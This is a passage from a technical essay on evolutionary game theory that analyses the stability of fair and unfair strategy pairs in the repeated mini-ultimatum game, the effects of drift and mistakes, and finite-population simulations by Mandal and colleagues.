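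Stability is also weaker just below the critical value than far below it. At δ = 0.3, always-low responders must exceed 41 per cent before low offers earn more than fair ones, but at δ = 0.5 they need to exceed only 10 per cent. Both cases count as stable because the condition requires resistance only to mutants that are rare enough.

Above the critical value, the population loses its fair offers first and its high demands much later. At δ = 0.9, always-low proposers earn more than complier proposers against either kind of responder, so they spread until they replace the compliers. Complier responders earn more than always-low responders until about 99 per cent of proposers are always-low, because the remaining complier proposers still reward high demands. Always-low responders earn slightly more only after that, 0.05 against 0.045, because they skip the one rejection at the start of each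 game. By then, responders' average earnings have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05.

More sophisticated proposers would not change the critical value. Against a complier responder, a proposer who has already obtained a low demand does best to keep offering 0.05, which earns 0.95 each round and keeps the demand low. The only decision is whether to take one rejection to lower the demand, and if that is worthwhile, it is best done immediately. The most profitable strategy is therefore to offer high in every round or low in every round. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) relies on a similar fact for a class of symmetric games without discounting, where playing some single move in every round does as well against any reactive strategy as anything else. That result does not cover the ultimatum game, because it requires each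 player's payoff to be a sum of two parts, one for each player's move. In the ultimatum game, raising the offer gains the proposer 0.5 if the demand is high and loses 0.45 if it is low, so the payoff is not such a sum.

### The contrast with tit for tat

Reciprocators become less stable as the repeated ultimatum game gets longer, whereas tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is stable only if δ is high enough. A complier uses the same copying rule as tit for tat, but copying affects the player who moved first differently in the two games.

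The table compares the payoffs per round in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma with those in the mini-ultimatum game.

| | Round 1 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator against tit for tat | 3 | 3 |
| Constant defector against tit for tat | 5 | 1 |
| Complier proposer against a complier responder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always-low proposer against a complier responder | 0 | 0.95 |

The defector gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in each later round, so defection becomes less attractive as later rounds get more weight, and δ must be above a minimum to deter it. The low-offering proposer loses 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.45 in each later round, so low offers become more attractive as δ rises, and δ must be below a maximum to deter them.

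*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* explains that players in the prisoner's dilemma can punish defectors by defecting in later rounds. Copying a defection therefore punishes the defector. But in the ultimatum game, a responder who copies a low offer lowers their demand, which lets the proposer keep the larger share. The complier responder punishes the proposer once, through the opening demand of 0.5, and then accepts low offers. That single rejection may be most of what the proposer experiences in a short game, but it is a small loss in a long one.

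Mandal and colleagues explain the result similarly and note that it differs from the usual finding on cooperation. They say a short game is enough for compliers to sustain fairness. A short game is also necessary for the double-complier pair, because above the critical value the pair cannot resist low offers.

Copying does enforce fairness when proposers use it, however, rather than undermining it as it does when responders use it. A proposer who answers a low demand with a low offer takes 0.45 from the responder in that round, so the proposer earns money by punishing, whereas a responder who rejects a low offer loses 0.05.

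To deter low offers, a responder must answer them with a high demand. Always-high is the only one of the four simple strategies that does this and can be part of a fair pair. The anti-complier also answers low offers with a high demand, but it can't be part of a fair pair because it answers high offers with a low demand.

Intermediate strategies would also work. Suppose a responder opens with a high demand, always demands 0.5 after a high offer, and demands 0.5 with probability q after a low one. An always-low proposer then scores 0.95δ(1−q), which is below 0.5 if q is greater than 1 − 0.526/δ. At δ = 0.9, q must be above 0.415. Even as δ approaches 1, a probability of 0.474 is enough. Paired with a complier proposer, a responder who gives in to slightly more than half of low offers can therefore resist always-low mutants in a game of any length. The failure above the critical value occurs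 because the responder gives in every time, and a model limited to deterministic strategies has no option between that and never giving in.

### The twelve contests

Each row of the table gives a fair resident pair and each column an unfair mutant pair, with the proposer's strategy first. "Tie" means a mutant earns exactly as much as the residents in that role. "Same" means both pairs use the same strategy in that role.

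| Resident pair | Always-low, always-low | Always-low, complier | Complier, always-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-high, always-high | fails: responders tie | fails: responders tie | fails: both roles tie |
| Always-high, complier | fails: responders tie; low offers spread above 0.526 | fails: same responder; low offers spread above 0.526 | fails: both roles tie |
| Complier, always-high | stable at every δ | fails: responders tie | fails: same proposer |
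| Complier, complier | stable below 0.526; low offers spread above it | fails: same responder; low offers spread above 0.526 | fails: same proposer |

Only two of the twelve contests ever end in a pass for the fair pair, both against the always-low pair. In most of the failures, however, no mutant earns more than a resident, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the mutants invade successfully.

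Four of these failures result only from how the contest is set up. When double compliers face an always-low proposer paired with a complier responder, the "mutant" responder is the same as the resident responder, so their earnings cannot differ and the strict inequality fails automatically. Mandal and colleagues report that the double-complier pair cannot withstand this mutant pair at any δ. At δ = 0.3, though, the only new strategy is the proposer's, which scores 0.285 against the residents' 0.5, and selection removes it. Above the critical value of δ, the mutant proposer does spread, as it does against double compliers in the first column. The always-high proposer with a complier responder fails against this mutant pair in the same way, and the mutant proposer actually invades only when δ is above 0.526.

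The other two cases of an identical strategy are harmless at every δ. If the resident proposer is a complier and the mutant pair is a complier proposer and an always-low responder, only the responder is new, and it scores δ(h−l) less than the residents. Both contests would pass a test that ignored the role in which nothing changes.

The remaining six failures involve ties between distinct strategies. The fair pair that did best in the first column, a complier proposer with an always-high responder, has such a tie in the second, because a complier responder facing a complier proposer earns 0.5, just as an always-high responder does. This tie matters only if chance, or a sequence of neutral changes, makes complier responders common, so Mandal and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as a failure to prevent invasion. When the two mutants first appear, the low-offering proposer earns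 almost nothing, since nearly every responder refuses its offers. At δ = 0.9, complier responders would have to make up more than 58 per cent of their population before low offers paid, and their earnings against the resident proposers give them no advantage that would raise their share to that level. Below the critical value, low offers would not pay even if all responders were compliers.

With an always-high proposer, responders tie as they do in the one-shot game, and a longer game does not break the tie because the proposer never reacts. If the resident responders are also always-high, low offers become profitable once about 53 per cent of responders are low-demanding, the same threshold as in the one-shot game. If the resident responders are compliers, the threshold is lower because they also give in after one round. At δ = 0.3, low offers become profitable once a third of responders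 are always-low.

An always-high proposer paired with either fair responder ties in both roles against a complier proposer and an always-low responder. These mutants are labelled unfair because of how they treat each other, but neither harms the residents. Their arrival can even strengthen fairness. Complier proposers earn slightly more than always-high proposers by exploiting the few low-demanding responders, who earn less as a result and die out. Some complier proposers remain, and they would punish the next responder who lowered a demand.

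A mutant in some role earns strictly more than the residents in only four of the twelve contests, and only when δ is above the critical value. In all four, the resident responder is a complier and the successful mutant is an always-low proposer. When the resident responder is always-high, no mutant earns strictly more than the residents at any δ.

The number of fair pairs that count as stable therefore depends heavily on how the definition treats ties. Dubey and colleagues distinguish the "face-value" reading used here, which counts mutants that appear in one role alone, from a "simultaneous deviation" reading, which requires mutants to appear in both roles at once. If the second reading also requires that no player can gain by switching alone, a pair that ties in one role can still be stable as long as the residents earn strictly more in the other. If both roles tie, the residents need an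 advantage against the mutants themselves in at least one role. Under this reading, the fair pairs pass all twelve contests below the critical value and eight above it, compared with two and one under the face-value reading.

Both counts are poor measures of how safe fairness is. Under the lenient reading, two always-high players count as resistant, although low-demanding responders can accumulate among them without losing payoff. The strict reading accounts for that danger but also excludes a pair because one of its members has been compared with itself. The payoffs are more informative because they show where a mutant gains, where it loses, and where only chance determines whether it spreads.

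### The always-low pair never loses its stability

The same two comparisons show how fair mutants do in a population of always-low players. Always-high mutants lose in every round, as they would in the one-shot game.

Compliers come closer to matching the scores of the always-low residents. A complier proposer offers 0.5 once, sees the low demand, and offers 0.05 from then on, for a score of 0.5 + 0.45δ. A complier responder refuses one offer and accepts all later ones, for a score of 0.05δ. At δ = 0.9 these scores are 0.905 and 0.045, compared with 0.95 and 0.05 for the residents. Compliers lose only in the first round, so in total a proposer earns 0.45 less than a resident and a responder 0.05 less, however long the game is expected to last. In longer games this loss is a smaller share of total earnings. The always-low pair is therefore stable against all four fair pairs at every δ below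 1, as Mandal and colleagues find.

Thus the always-low pair and the pair of a complier proposer with an always-high responder are each stable against the other. A population that begins near either pair stays there, so repetition alone does not move it from unfairness to fairness.

The share of fair players needed for fairness to spread depends on δ. At δ = 0.3, complier proposers do better than always-low proposers only if more than 39 per cent of responders are always-high, and always-high responders do better than always-low responders only if more than 27 per cent of proposers are compliers. At δ = 0.9, these thresholds are about 8 and 11 per cent. Fair players still cannot spread from very small numbers, but in a long game a relatively small group in each role would be enough. Chance sometimes produces such groups in a finite population, so Mandal and colleagues also simulate many successive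 mutations.

The other two unfair pairs are less secure. When a complier proposer faces an always-low responder, a responder who raises the demand to 0.5 earns δ(h−l) more, so high demands spread at every δ. When an always-low proposer faces a complier responder and δ is below the critical value, a proposer who switches to high offers earns 0.5 instead of 0.95δ, and the population moves to fair play. Above the critical value, switching no longer increases the proposer's payoff, and Mandal and colleagues find that the unfair pair becomes stable against both fair pairs with an always-high responder. It is not stable against the two fair pairs with a complier responder, but only because the responders are identical.

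## What the pairwise tests leave out: neutral changes, mistakes and unequal demands

When players in each role can use any of the four strategies, rather than only the resident's or the mutant's, no fair pair is a strict Nash equilibrium, so by Selten's result none is evolutionarily stable. A player in a fair population can switch between always-high and complier and still earn exactly 0.5, because nobody makes the low move that the two strategies respond to differently. Of the sixteen possible pairs, only the one in which both players are always-low is strict, and it is strict at every δ.

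Mandal and colleagues also assume that nobody makes mistakes. The thresholds for neutral changes, the effects of mistakes and the case of h = 0.8 are calculations from their payoffs, not results they published.

### How a fair population can drift into unfairness

Suppose the population consists of complier proposers and always-high responders, the pair that resists always-low mutants at every δ. Complier responders can replace some of the always-high responders by chance, because the proposers offer 0.5 to both.

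An always-low proposer averages 0.95δc when a share c of the responders are compliers. Above the critical value of δ, low offers therefore earn more than high ones once c exceeds 0.526/δ, which is 58 per cent at δ = 0.9, as before, and 88 per cent at δ = 0.6. Past that threshold the change speeds up, because complier responders collect 0.05 from most low offers and always-high responders collect nothing from them. Always-low proposers take over, followed eventually by always-low responders.

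A fair population can also become unfair through its proposers at any δ, but only after a neutral change in each role. Always-high proposers must first replace the compliers by chance. No proposer then reacts to a low demand, so always-low responders earn 0.5 like everyone else and can become common by chance too. Once they exceed the one-shot threshold of 53 per cent, low offers earn more than fair ones.

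The two changes have to happen in that order, because a responder who demands 0.05 loses 0.45δ against each proposer who is a complier. Low demands are therefore neutral only when no compliers are left.

Low demands also give compliers a chance to return, because a complier proposer earns 0.45δ more from each always-low responder than an always-high proposer does. Suppose 70 per cent of responders are always-low, the rest are always-high, all proposers are always-high, and δ is 0.9. A mutant always-low proposer, who offers 0.05, would earn 0.665, while a mutant complier would earn 0.78. If the complier appears first and spreads, responders again earn more by making high demands, and the population returns to fairness. Longer games widen the range of populations in which this recovery can happen, because always-low responders must be more common before always-low proposers earn more than compliers.

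Rare mutants also bias the drift. A few always-low proposers give complier responders a slight advantage over always-high responders, which moves the population closer to accepting low offers. A few always-low responders have the opposite effect, because they give complier proposers an advantage.

### The same weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tit for tat has a similar problem. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, a constant defector averages 1.4 against tit for tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. Defectors therefore earn more than the residents, who average 3, once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 per cent of the population.

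Like tit-for-tat players, complier proposers can be lost through drift, and a population without them no longer punishes low demands. Among responders, the danger is instead drift towards copying.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomness, and not just tit for tat. When everyone follows the same pure strategy, most possible sequences of moves never occur, and a mutant who would behave differently only in those sequences earns the same as the residents. Other mutants can then produce the missing sequences, so that the difference affects payoffs. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about reciprocity.

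In *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012), van Veelen distinguished neutral mutants that only join a population from those that "open doors" for mutants with an advantage. An invasion is indirect if the successful mutant could not have spread without the neutral one. García and van Veelen showed in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that repeated games with a conflict between individual and collective interests always allow indirect invasions if the continuation probability is large enough.

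*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also reports simulations by the same two researchers, García and van Veelen, with no limit on how complex a strategy could become. With δ at 0.75 and populations of 512 or 1,024, play moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. They argue that more sophisticated cognition cannot remove this instability, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which kinds of mutants appear.

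Their theorem doesn't apply directly to the ultimatum game, where every accepted split has the same total and mutual high play creates no collective gain. The fair pairs are still open to indirect invasion, through complier responders when δ is above the critical value and through always-high proposers at any δ.

### A way out of unfairness that the model excludes

In the prisoner's dilemma, neutral mutants can also lead a population out of defection. Players who always defect earn the same as "suspicious" tit-for-tat players, who defect first and then copy their opponent's last move. García and van Veelen show that when suspicious players are common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can spread.

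The always-low pair in the ultimatum model has no neutral mutants, but only because Mandal and colleagues make every complier open high. If the opening move were free, each role would have eight deterministic reactive strategies instead of four. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) recommend including every strategy of the same complexity. They found that a hand-picked set of three strategies in the prisoner's dilemma led to more cooperation than the full set.

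Leaving out strategies may have the opposite effect here. Suppose a proposer offers 0.05 in the first round and then copies the responder's last demand. Against always-low responders, this suspicious complier earns 0.95, the same as an always-low proposer, so it can become common by chance. An always-high responder facing a suspicious complier gets nothing in the first round and 0.5 in every later round, for a score of 0.5δ. An always-low responder scores 0.05. Demanding high earns more than demanding low once suspicious compliers make up more than 0.1/δ of the proposers, which is 11 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 33 per cent at δ = 0.3. As high demands spread, ordinary compliers earn more than suspicious ones because they avoid the first rejection, and the population becomes fair.

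In a long game, a population therefore needs much less drift to leave unfairness by this path (11 per cent) than to enter it (more than half). Adding the missing strategies also creates no new neutral mutants for the complier proposer and always-high responder, since anyone who opens low against either loses money. The four-strategy model probably understates how well fairness does in long games, though the thresholds alone do not determine how often a population crosses them.

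### One mistake in each fair pair

Always-high players and compliers stop being interchangeable when someone makes a low move by accident.

| Proposer and responder | After one mistaken low offer | After one mistaken low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Always-high, always-high | one rejection, then fair play | no loss |
| Always-high, complier | one rejection, one high offer with a low demand, then fair play | no loss |
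| Complier, always-high | one rejection, then fair play | one rejection in the next round, then fair play |
| Complier, complier | rejections in every second round | rejections in every second round |

Suppose two compliers are playing and the proposer offers 0.05 by mistake. The responder demands 0.5, so the offer fails. In the next round, the proposer copies the high demand and offers 0.5, while the responder copies the low offer and demands 0.05. Both earn 0.5. The proposer then copies the low demand and the responder copies the high offer, so the offer fails again. Failed and successful rounds alternate until another mistake, so each player averages 0.25 instead of 0.5.

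A second mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to leave both players making low moves as high ones. If the two players are equally prone to rare mistakes, each of the four combinations of offer and demand occurs in a quarter of the rounds over a very long game. The proposer then averages 0.4875 and the responder 0.2625, so even without mutants, complier responders get little more than half of what fair play would give them. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) report a matching result for the prisoner's dilemma in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, where two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes earn halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

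An always-high responder demands 0.5 whatever has just happened, which prevents the alternation. The complier proposer copies that demand, so it returns to fair offers after a single failure.

This gives always-high responders an advantage over compliers. If each player makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time and δ is 0.9, an always-high responder scores 0.491 against a complier proposer, while a complier responder scores 0.458. Switching from always-high to complier, which was neutral without mistakes, now lowers a responder's payoff. In a large population, that should stop complier responders from becoming common enough for low offers to raise a proposer's payoff.

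### Mistakes also weaken the proposers' punishment

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that mistakes can solve the problem Boyd and Lorberbaum found. When players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Unconditional defection and a modified version of tit for tat both meet this condition.

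The complier proposer and always-high responder resisted always-low mutants at every δ, but with the same 1 per cent mistakes and δ = 0.9 they are no longer a Nash equilibrium. After the responder makes a low demand by mistake, the complier offers 0.05 in the next round and earns nothing, because the responder demands 0.5 again. An always-high proposer ignores the mistake and earns 0.5 in that round. Overall, the always-high proposer scores 0.495 and the complier 0.491.

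Baek and colleagues describe the same sequence in the prisoner's dilemma. A single mistake can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other repeatedly, which lowers both players' payoffs, so unconditional cooperators replace them and defectors then replace the cooperators. In one set of simulations with 100 players and the four deterministic reactive strategies, the population consisted of constant defectors 62 per cent of the time.

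In the ultimatum game, mistakes eventually favour low demands as well. An always-low responder gains about 0.0005 per round by accepting the occasional offer of 0.05 that an always-high proposer makes by accident. This gain outweighs the losses from meeting compliers only when fewer than about one proposer in 800 is a complier. Still, with mistakes, selection weakly favours both changes that were neutral without them.

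The process partly corrects itself. Once more than about 1.1 per cent of responders are always-low, the extra money complier proposers take from them exceeds what compliers lose through mistakes, and compliers again do better than always-high proposers. A steady supply of always-low mutants could therefore keep the punishment in place. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports a comparable benefit: mutations make cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. If mutants are too rare, the compliers may disappear before always-low responders reach that share.

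Chance may matter more than selection when the differences are this small. In *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, Graser and van Veelen make a similar point about how weakly selection acts on individual parts of the game.

### A fair pair that can withstand mistakes

Strategies that remember both players' moves can handle mistakes better. Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many fairly simple evolutionarily stable strategies once players make mistakes. Two well-known examples are contrite tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

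A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that this strategy works much better than ordinary tit for tat when players make the wrong move, but is vulnerable when they misperceive a move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund found that it corrects mistakes and also exploits unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from spreading and making it easier for defectors to invade.

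A contrite rule also works in the mini-ultimatum game. Under one such rule, both players make high moves, except that both make low moves for one round after a high offer meets a low demand. A responder who lowers the demand is then offered 0.05 instead of 0.5 in the next round, and accepts it. The proposer earns 0.95 from this punishment, whereas a complier who punishes an always-high responder earns nothing.

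For any δ between 0 and 1, a player who departs from this rule loses money in every situation:

| Situation | Departure | Loss to the player, counting later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair play | proposer offers 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fair play | responder demands 0.05 | 0.45δ |
| Punishment round | proposer offers 0.5 | 0.45(1−δ) |
| Punishment round | responder demands 0.5 | 0.05 |

The pair therefore meets Boyd's condition, and sufficiently rare mistakes make it strict. When δ is below about 0.11, the player who loses least by deviating is a responder who lowers the demand in fair play. Between about 0.11 and 0.89 it is a punished responder who holds out, and above that it is a proposer who forgives. At δ = 0.9 a proposer loses 0.045 by forgiving, so even here the incentive to punish is modest.

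Responders in Mandal and colleagues' model cannot follow this rule, because a reactive strategy ignores the player's own last move. Mandal and colleagues leave mistakes and strategies with more memory to future work.

### Demanding 0.8 instead of half

Mandal and colleagues set h at 0.5 because they regard any other split as unfair. Their formulas also work for other values of h and give no advantage to an equal split.

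Suppose h is 0.8, so a proposer who makes the high offer keeps 0.2. An always-low proposer still earns nothing from always-high responders, which is less than 0.2. A responder who lowers the demand against a complier proposer now loses 0.75 in each later round instead of 0.45. Both comparisons remain strict, so the complier proposer and always-high responder resist always-low mutants at every δ, as they did when h was 0.5. The same holds if h is 0.2, so these strategies protect whatever share the responder demands, whether or not it is equal.

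The size of that share does affect how easily drift can undermine the pair.

| High amount h | Resists always-low mutants | Critical δ for two compliers | Complier responders needed before low offers pay, at δ = 0.9 | Always-low responders needed when all proposers are always-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at every δ | 0.84 | 94% | 84% |
| 0.5 | at every δ | 0.53 | 58% | 53% |
| 0.8 | at every δ | 0.21 | 23% | 21% |

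The last column assumes that the remaining responders are always-high. A proposer who keeps only 0.2 has little to lose by trying a low offer, so the attempt becomes worthwhile when fewer responders accept it. Drift therefore favours smaller demands over larger ones, even below half, so a demand of 0.2 is safer than a demand of half.

Allowing several amounts at once creates another problem, because a proposer who copies demands can reward responders for demanding more than half. Suppose players can choose 0.05, 0.5 or 0.8, and a complier proposer opens with 0.5 and then offers whatever the responder last demanded. Among responders who demand 0.5, a mutant who always demands 0.8 gets nothing in the first round and 0.8 in each later one, for a score of 0.8δ. This exceeds the other responders' score of 0.5 when δ is above 0.625, which means an expected length of more than about 2.7 rounds.

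A proposer who copied demands only up to 0.5 would remove this incentive, because the mutant would then earn nothing. But the equal split would survive only because the proposer's rule already contained that limit.

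## Fairness in finite populations over many mutations

A stable pair drives out any mutant that is rare enough, but stability alone does not determine how often a population will play that pair in the long run, because new mutants keep arriving and some succeed by luck. Molina and Earn (2021) point out in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that models of infinitely large populations leave out this kind of luck. In those models, a rare mutant that selection opposes always dies out, but in a finite population it can persist and even replace everyone else.

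The long-run frequency of a state therefore depends on how easily the population leaves it and returns to it. Suppose a population switches between one fair and one unfair state. If one mutant in 1,000 overturns the fair state and one in 100 overturns the unfair one, the population is fair about 91 per cent of the time. Swapping the two numbers reduces this to about 9 per cent, even though both states still resist nearly every mutant. The always-low pair and the pair with a complier proposer and an always-high responder resist each other at every δ, so a stability test cannot determine which is more common.

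### One step of the process

Mandal and colleagues simulate a population with N proposers and N responders. At the start of each step, all proposers use the same strategy and so do all responders. With four strategies per role, the population can be in any of sixteen states.

A mutant may then appear among the proposers, the responders, or both at once. Each player's payoff π is the average over all partners in the other role, and each player's fitness is e^(wπ), where w is the strength of selection. A proposer earning 0.95 is 1.57 times as likely to reproduce as one earning 0.5 when w is 1, but only 1.05 times as likely when w is 0.1.

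At each step that follows, one player in each role reproduces, with a probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen player in the same role. This continues until each mutant strategy has either disappeared or taken over its role (fixation). Only then can the next mutant appear. A mutant pair can take over both roles, either one, or neither, so it can lead to three new states or leave the old one in place.

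The probabilities of moving between states form a sixteen-by-sixteen matrix R. If the row vector α(0) gives each state's initial probability, then α(0)Rᵗ gives the probabilities after t steps. Mandal and colleagues multiply each state's probability by its fairness rate, the expected share of rounds with a high offer and a high demand, and add up the results.

When a mutant appears in only one role, everyone in the other role plays the same strategy, so the mutant's payoff advantage d does not change as it spreads. Its chance of fixation is then

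ρ = (1 − e^(−wd)) / (1 − e^(−Nwd)),

or 1/N if d is zero. With 50 players per role and w = 1, a neutral mutant takes over 2 per cent of the time. A mutant who earns 0.45 more than the residents does so 36 per cent of the time, and one who earns 0.05 less still succeeds about once in 220 attempts. No such simple formula covers mutants in both roles, because the success of each depends on how far the other has spread. Mandal and colleagues estimate those chances by running the births and deaths many times.

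### Earlier versions with one population or one mutant

The process extends one that Mandal and colleagues name after Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak. In 2006 Fudenberg and Imhof showed that when mutations are rare enough, a single population playing a symmetric game spends nearly all its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy. A small Markov chain over those states can then replace a much larger one that tracks every mix of strategies.

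*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2016) had already extended this result to games with a separate population for each role. The analysis then only needs to track uniform states. Two populations of 20 players with four strategies each have sixteen uniform states, out of about three million possible mixtures. In the limit of very rare mutations, only one role changes at a time, so the simple formula for ρ is enough.

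Mandal and colleagues add mutants that appear in both roles at once, to match the definition of stability they use for infinite populations. With a mutation rate of 0.01 in each role, a particular pair of mutants appears about a hundredth as often as a particular single mutant, so this addition should change the long-run results only slightly.

The process also assumes that mutants in the same role never overlap, however high the mutation rate. This is realistic only if a second mutant is unlikely to arrive before the first has died out or taken over, so the approximation suits small populations or very low mutation rates. Veller and Hayward estimate that, for two independent sites in human DNA, it holds for populations of up to about 1,500. If players often experiment with new strategies, it would fail in much smaller populations.

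### How long a mutant takes to succeed or fail

Mandal and colleagues report that 10,000 rounds of births and deaths are enough to estimate the chances of fixation. They checked this in two contests between pairs of strategies, at δ = 0.9 and with populations of up to 80 players per role. In the first contest, neither pair can invade the other. In the second, an always-low proposer and an anti-complier responder face an anti-complier proposer and a complier responder, and each pair can invade the other. Neither contest covers the case Veller and Hayward warn about, in which each change in one role makes a further change in the other profitable. Strong selection can then keep both populations mixed for a long time.

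The average time to fixation was nearly the same at selection strengths of 0.001 and 0.1. It rose about 10,000-fold as the populations grew from 2 to 80 players per role. The main results use selection strengths of up to 1 and populations of up to 100, so the check does not cover the most extreme settings.

Neutral mutants provide a rough check on whether the limit is long enough. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) gives the average time until a neutral mutant in a well-mixed population disappears or takes over. For 100 players it is about 520 births and deaths, because most mutants disappear quickly. The few that take over need far longer. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) gives their average time as N² − N, which is 9,900 for 100 players. About two in five of these successful mutants would need more than 10,000 births and deaths,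 so a limit of 10,000 could miss some successes in the largest populations. The effect on the long-run results should be small, because Mandal and colleagues use a formula instead of simulation for mutants in a single role, which are by far the most common.

### How fairness changes with δ and population size

The simulations use h = 0.5, l = 0.05 and a mutation rate of 0.01 in both roles. Population sizes range from 2 to 100 players per role, δ ranges from 0.03 to 0.99, and the selection strength is 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Mandal and colleagues start every run with always-low proposers and always-low responders to test whether fairness can emerge from unfairness. They record the average fairness rate after 100,000 steps, which they call generations.

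At a selection strength of 0.1, they find that fairness barely depends on δ or population size. At 0.5 and 1, fairness falls as populations grow and as δ rises. In large populations, it also drops suddenly near the critical value of δ, about 0.526, above which a population of compliers in both roles can no longer resist low offers.

The formula for ρ explains why the drop is sudden only in large populations. When everyone is a complier, an always-low proposer earns 0.025 less than the residents at δ = 0.5 and 0.0225 more at δ = 0.55. With ten players per role and w = 1, this change raises its chance of taking over only from 8.9 to 11 per cent. With 100 players per role, the chance rises from 0.23 to 2.5 per cent, about elevenfold.

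Mandal and colleagues compare δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9 in more detail, with 50 players per role and w = 1. They describe the two fair pairs with complier proposers as predominant at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.9, the pair of two compliers almost disappears, and the pair of a complier proposer and an always-high responder accounts for most of the remaining fairness. The pair of an always-low proposer and a complier responder, rare in short games, becomes common.

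The table gives approximate frequencies for the same settings, calculated from the model's payoffs and the formula for ρ, leaving out simultaneous mutants. Mandal and colleagues did not publish these values.

| Proposer and responder | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-low, always-low | 44% | 36% |
| Always-low, complier | under 1% | 38% |
| Complier, always-high | 14% | 13% |
| Complier, complier | 15% | 1% |
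| Always-high, always-high | 7% | 6% |
| Always-high, complier | 8% | under 1% |
| Anti-complier, anti-complier | 4% | 2% |
| The other nine states | 7% | 3% |

The calculation reproduces the changes that Mandal and colleagues describe between the two values of δ. However, at δ = 0.3 the always-low pair is more common than the two fair pairs with complier proposers put together, so those two are "predominant" only among the fair pairs.

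At δ = 0.9, the always-low proposer with a complier responder spreads for two reasons. A complier responder facing always-low proposers earns only 0.005 less than an always-low responder, so the two replace each other almost by chance. Proposers also gain nothing by raising their offers, whereas at δ = 0.3 proposers who offer 0.5 earn more and soon take over.

### How a small population escapes unfairness

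No mutant does better than the residents in an always-low population, so fairness can emerge only if a mutant who earns less succeeds by luck. It is usually easiest for the responders to change first. An always-high responder facing always-low proposers earns nothing, only 0.05 less than the other responders. If always-high responders take over by chance, low offers earn nothing, so a proposer who offers 0.5 has a large advantage. With 50 players per role and w = 1, such a proposer takes over 39 per cent of the time.

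The first of these two changes becomes much harder as the population grows:

| Players per role | Chance that an always-high responder takes over from always-low ones, w = 1 | Chance for a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.46% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.035% | 1% |

A fair population, in contrast, can become unfair through neutral changes, whose chance of success falls only in inverse proportion to population size. Larger populations therefore spend more time in the always-low state. Mandal and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in fairness to weaker random fluctuations and the stability of the always-low pair.

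Veller and Hayward found a similar effect of population size in other games. When two populations tried to coordinate on the same activity, larger populations spent more of their time coordinating. In a signalling game, the most common state in small populations was not an equilibrium, because neutral and nearly neutral changes kept moving the population away from equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, such departures from the strict equilibrium help fairness.

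None of this depends on repetition, because a responder can give up 0.05, and proposers can evolve higher offers in response, even if every pair meets only once. Rand and colleagues had already found fairness in finite populations playing the one-shot game, so finding it in a repeated game does not show that repetition caused it.

### What would happen without selection

If payoffs had no effect on reproduction, all sixteen states would be equally common in the long run. The fairness rate would still be well above zero, and it would depend on δ, because three of the four strategies in each role open with a high move. The expected rate can be calculated by following each pair's moves:

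- The four fair pairs are fair in every round.
- An always-high player with an anti-complier in the other role is fair in the first round only. There are two such pairs, each with a fairness rate of 1−δ.
- A complier with an anti-complier is fair once every four rounds, starting with the first. There are two such pairs, each with a rate of 1/(1+δ+δ²+δ³).
- Two anti-compliers are fair in every second round, for a rate of 1/(1+δ).
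- The seven pairs with at least one always-low player are never fair.

The average over all sixteen states is therefore

[4 + 2(1−δ) + 2/(1+δ+δ²+δ³) + 1/(1+δ)] / 16.

This rate is 9/16, or about 0.56, as δ approaches 0, and 5/16, or about 0.31, as δ approaches 1. It is about 0.47 at δ = 0.3 and 0.33 at δ = 0.9. Nine of the sixteen pairs open with a fair round, but only four stay fair, so the rate falls as δ rises and later rounds count for more.

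The results at a selection strength of 0.1 should be close to this baseline in the smallest populations, where chance outweighs payoffs. Fairness there should fall from about 0.55 to 0.31 across the range of δ that Mandal and colleagues simulated. They describe the level as nearly uniform and attribute this to drift mattering more than payoffs under weak selection. But drift alone would lower fairness by more than 40 per cent as games get longer. They present the results as a colour map, where such a decline is easy to overlook.

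Under stronger selection (w = 1), with 50 players per role, the calculation behind the table of states gives a fairness rate of 0.51 at δ = 0.3 and 0.22 at δ = 0.9. About half of this fall would occur in the baseline, without selection. Selection raises fairness slightly above the baseline at δ = 0.3 and reduces it to a third below the baseline at δ = 0.9.

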